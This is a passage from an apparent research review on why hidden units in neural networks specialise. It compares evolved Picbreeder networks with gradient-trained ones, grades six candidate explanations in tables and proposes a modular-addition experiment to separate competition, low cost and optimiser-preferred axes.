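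The evolved networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors looked at 15 pictures at a time and chose which ones to breed. The program then randomly changed the weights, connections and activation functions of the underlying networks. One resulting picture was a skull. Kumar and colleagues rewrote its network in ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then took a second network with the same layers and activation functions but random initial weights, and trained it by stochastic gradient descent until it drew the same skull.

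In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in early layers, and different units corresponded to the overall shape, eyes, nose and mouth. Changing a single weight could open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the network trained by gradient descent, the units' pictures were an irregular patchwork, the two halves of the skull became symmetric only at the output, and changing a weight distorted the picture. Two other pictures gave similar results, and a trained network of ReLU units was also disordered. A rotation might have revealed order, so the researchers also examined other directions in the hidden layers and changed the weights along random directions. They still found disorder in the trained network.

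The two networks clearly have very different units despite sharing an architecture and output, and gradient descent didn't give units recognisable roles. But this isn't a fair comparison of search methods, because people guided the evolution, which had designed the connections and activation functions along with the weights. The target picture was also the evolved network's own output, so a neat solution was certain to exist for that architecture. Kumar and colleagues don't claim that Picbreeder's search is better, and they expect similar disorder from evolutionary algorithms that pursue one fixed objective. Their evidence is mostly visual and includes no score for how specialised the units are.

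*Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) compares networks trained by gradient descent, by a genetic algorithm and by a form of evolutionary pre-training. After the pre-training, networks learned faster by gradient descent, and their representations changed differently during learning. The comparison helps separate the effects of starting weights from those of update rules, but faster learning doesn't show what single units do.

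Finding out whether gradient descent specialises units more than evolution does would require training the same network on the same data by both methods, stopping at the same error and scoring the units the same way. None of these studies does all of this.

### Grading the explanations

The tables below grade the candidate explanations on evidence from gradient-trained networks, and from evolved networks where they bear on cost. "Yes" means an explanation passes the test in at least one well-defined setting, not in neural networks generally. The proofs use models whose rules are fully specified, so the tables have no column for completeness.

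| Explanation | Is the outcome absent from the rules? | Is there a proof or a repeatable result? | Does it predict each unit's role? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry breaking | Partly: the symmetry argument needs no teacher, but in the main proofs a teacher supplies the roles | Yes: two ReLU units match their teacher from almost every start | Partly: each unit reaches the nearer teacher vector, under restricted starts |
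| Competition inside a unit | Yes: mixed units could also solve modular addition | Partly: proofs cover z² units with tiny weights, but not random ReLU units | Partly: starting sizes and phases favour one frequency in the z² theory |
| Competition between units | Yes in ordinary networks; no where engineers add a router or balance term | Partly: simulations agree with the general theory, but the proof covers only diagonal linear networks | Partly: early angles predict which units grow large, not which feature each carries |
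| Low cost | Partly: penalties don't mention features, but some of them favour particular axes | Partly: proofs identify the cheapest network, not the one that training finds | No: swapping two units leaves the cost unchanged |
| Preferred axes | Yes: an activation function acts on each unit without choosing its feature | Partly: theorems match the axes of two networks, but don't match features to axes | No: every unit has an equally good axis |
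| Structure of the data | Yes: units specialised without a router or cluster labels | Partly: the proof for clustered data assumes cubic functions | Partly: an equation gave the position of one unit's receptive field in 26 of 28 runs |

| Explanation | Does removing the cause remove the effect? | Are there adequate controls? | Does it hold in larger networks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry breaking | Yes: units with identical starting weights stay identical | Partly: researchers know the starting overlaps, but the teacher decides which directions count | Partly: simulations include 560 hidden units, but only one hidden layer and artificial inputs |
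| Competition inside a unit | Yes, for one unit: it settled on a blend when the target was purely quadratic | Partly: untrained units contain every frequency, but that doesn't replace a rotation test | No: the evidence comes from artificial tasks |
| Competition between units | Partly: winner-take-most vanished with one hidden unit, but so did most of the network's capacity | Partly: the study of competing modules included an ordinary network | Partly: competing modules specialised on photographs, but by design |
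| Low cost | Partly: removing penalties caused mixing in some tasks, but frequencies can separate without them | Partly: the evolved networks had a random second objective as a control, but they mainly test modules | No: the networks and tasks are small |
| Preferred axes | Yes: moving the axes of the activation function moved the alignment | Yes: random rotations and untrained networks both showed less alignment | Partly: the effect in language models is consistent but small |
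| Structure of the data | Yes: receptive fields stopped being local when images kept only their pairwise correlations | Yes: random rotations produced no specialised units | No: the controlled experiments used artificial data |

A low training objective and preferred axes may determine whether features line up with individual units, even though they predict units' roles poorly. Units are interchangeable under both, so neither can determine which unit represents a given feature.

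### An experiment to separate three explanations

Competition between units, efficiency and preferred axes usually act together, but a small experiment could separate them. Kunin and colleagues' version of modular addition, with p = 20 and three waves of unequal strength, is a good starting point because the features are known. The network would have 100 z² units, with separate incoming weights for the two numbers, and would be trained to output the wave pattern that represents their sum.

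All runs would use the same 400 pairs and the squared error. Unless a comparison requires otherwise, they would start with readouts of zero and small incoming weights drawn from a bell curve, and learn by plain gradient descent without a penalty. Each condition needs about 50 random starts.

For every unit, one would record which wave it follows and its purity (the strongest wave's share of the squared incoming weights on all three). Untrained units already have an average purity of about 0.54, so one would compare the scores with those of untrained networks and of random rotations of each trained layer.

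To test competition between units, one can train the 100 units together, then train each alone, as a network with one hidden unit, from the same starting weights. A unit trained alone still learns from its own error, but no other unit can reduce that error for it. If competition makes units follow different waves, the units trained together should cover all three waves, while most of those trained alone should follow the strongest.

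Testing the low-cost explanation requires a different starting point, because small starting weights already favour pure units through growth. One can start with a network that makes no errors but has mixed units. The three waves turn each pair of numbers into 12 values, a sine and a cosine for each wave of each number. There are 78 ways to multiply two of these values (12 squares and 66 products of different values). Weighted sums of 78 or more random z² units can produce all of these products, so 100 random units with suitably calculated readouts can solve the task exactly.

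This network has no error left, so gradient descent without a penalty wouldn't change it. One would then add a weak L₂,₃ penalty, the neutral choice for z² units in Morwani and colleagues' work. If favouring a smaller penalty is enough to produce specialised units, the units' purity should rise while the error stays close to zero.

A test for preferred axes would replace the network's squares with all the products of two hidden values, as in the model of Turnbull and colleagues. The readout could then undo any rotation of the hidden values. With plain gradient descent and starting weights drawn from a normal distribution, symmetry guarantees that the units are on average no purer than rotated directions, so this run would only check the measurements. Repeating it with Adam would be more informative, because Adam would then be the only source of preferred axes. The model has 5,050 products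 for each output instead of 100 squares, so the fair comparison is between each network's units and random rotations of the same network.

| Explanation | What changes | Result in favour | Result against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition between units | Units train together or alone | Units spread across the waves only when they train together | Units spread equally well when they train alone |
| Low cost | A network with mixed units and no error trains with or without a penalty | Purity rises with the penalty | Units stay mixed although the cost falls |
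| Preferred axes from the optimiser | The network with all products trains by gradient descent or Adam | With Adam, units are purer than random rotations | Units and rotations are equally pure with both optimisers |

Mechanisms can combine. For example, competition might spread units across waves while a penalty removes the last traces of other waves from each unit. If purity is high in the first comparison, which has no penalty, then a penalty isn't necessary for specialisation in this task, even if the second comparison shows that it is sufficient. The first comparison can also test whether units' roles are predictable. Before training, one can calculate which wave each unit would favour if it learned alone, then count how often units end up with the predicted wave when all 100 train together.
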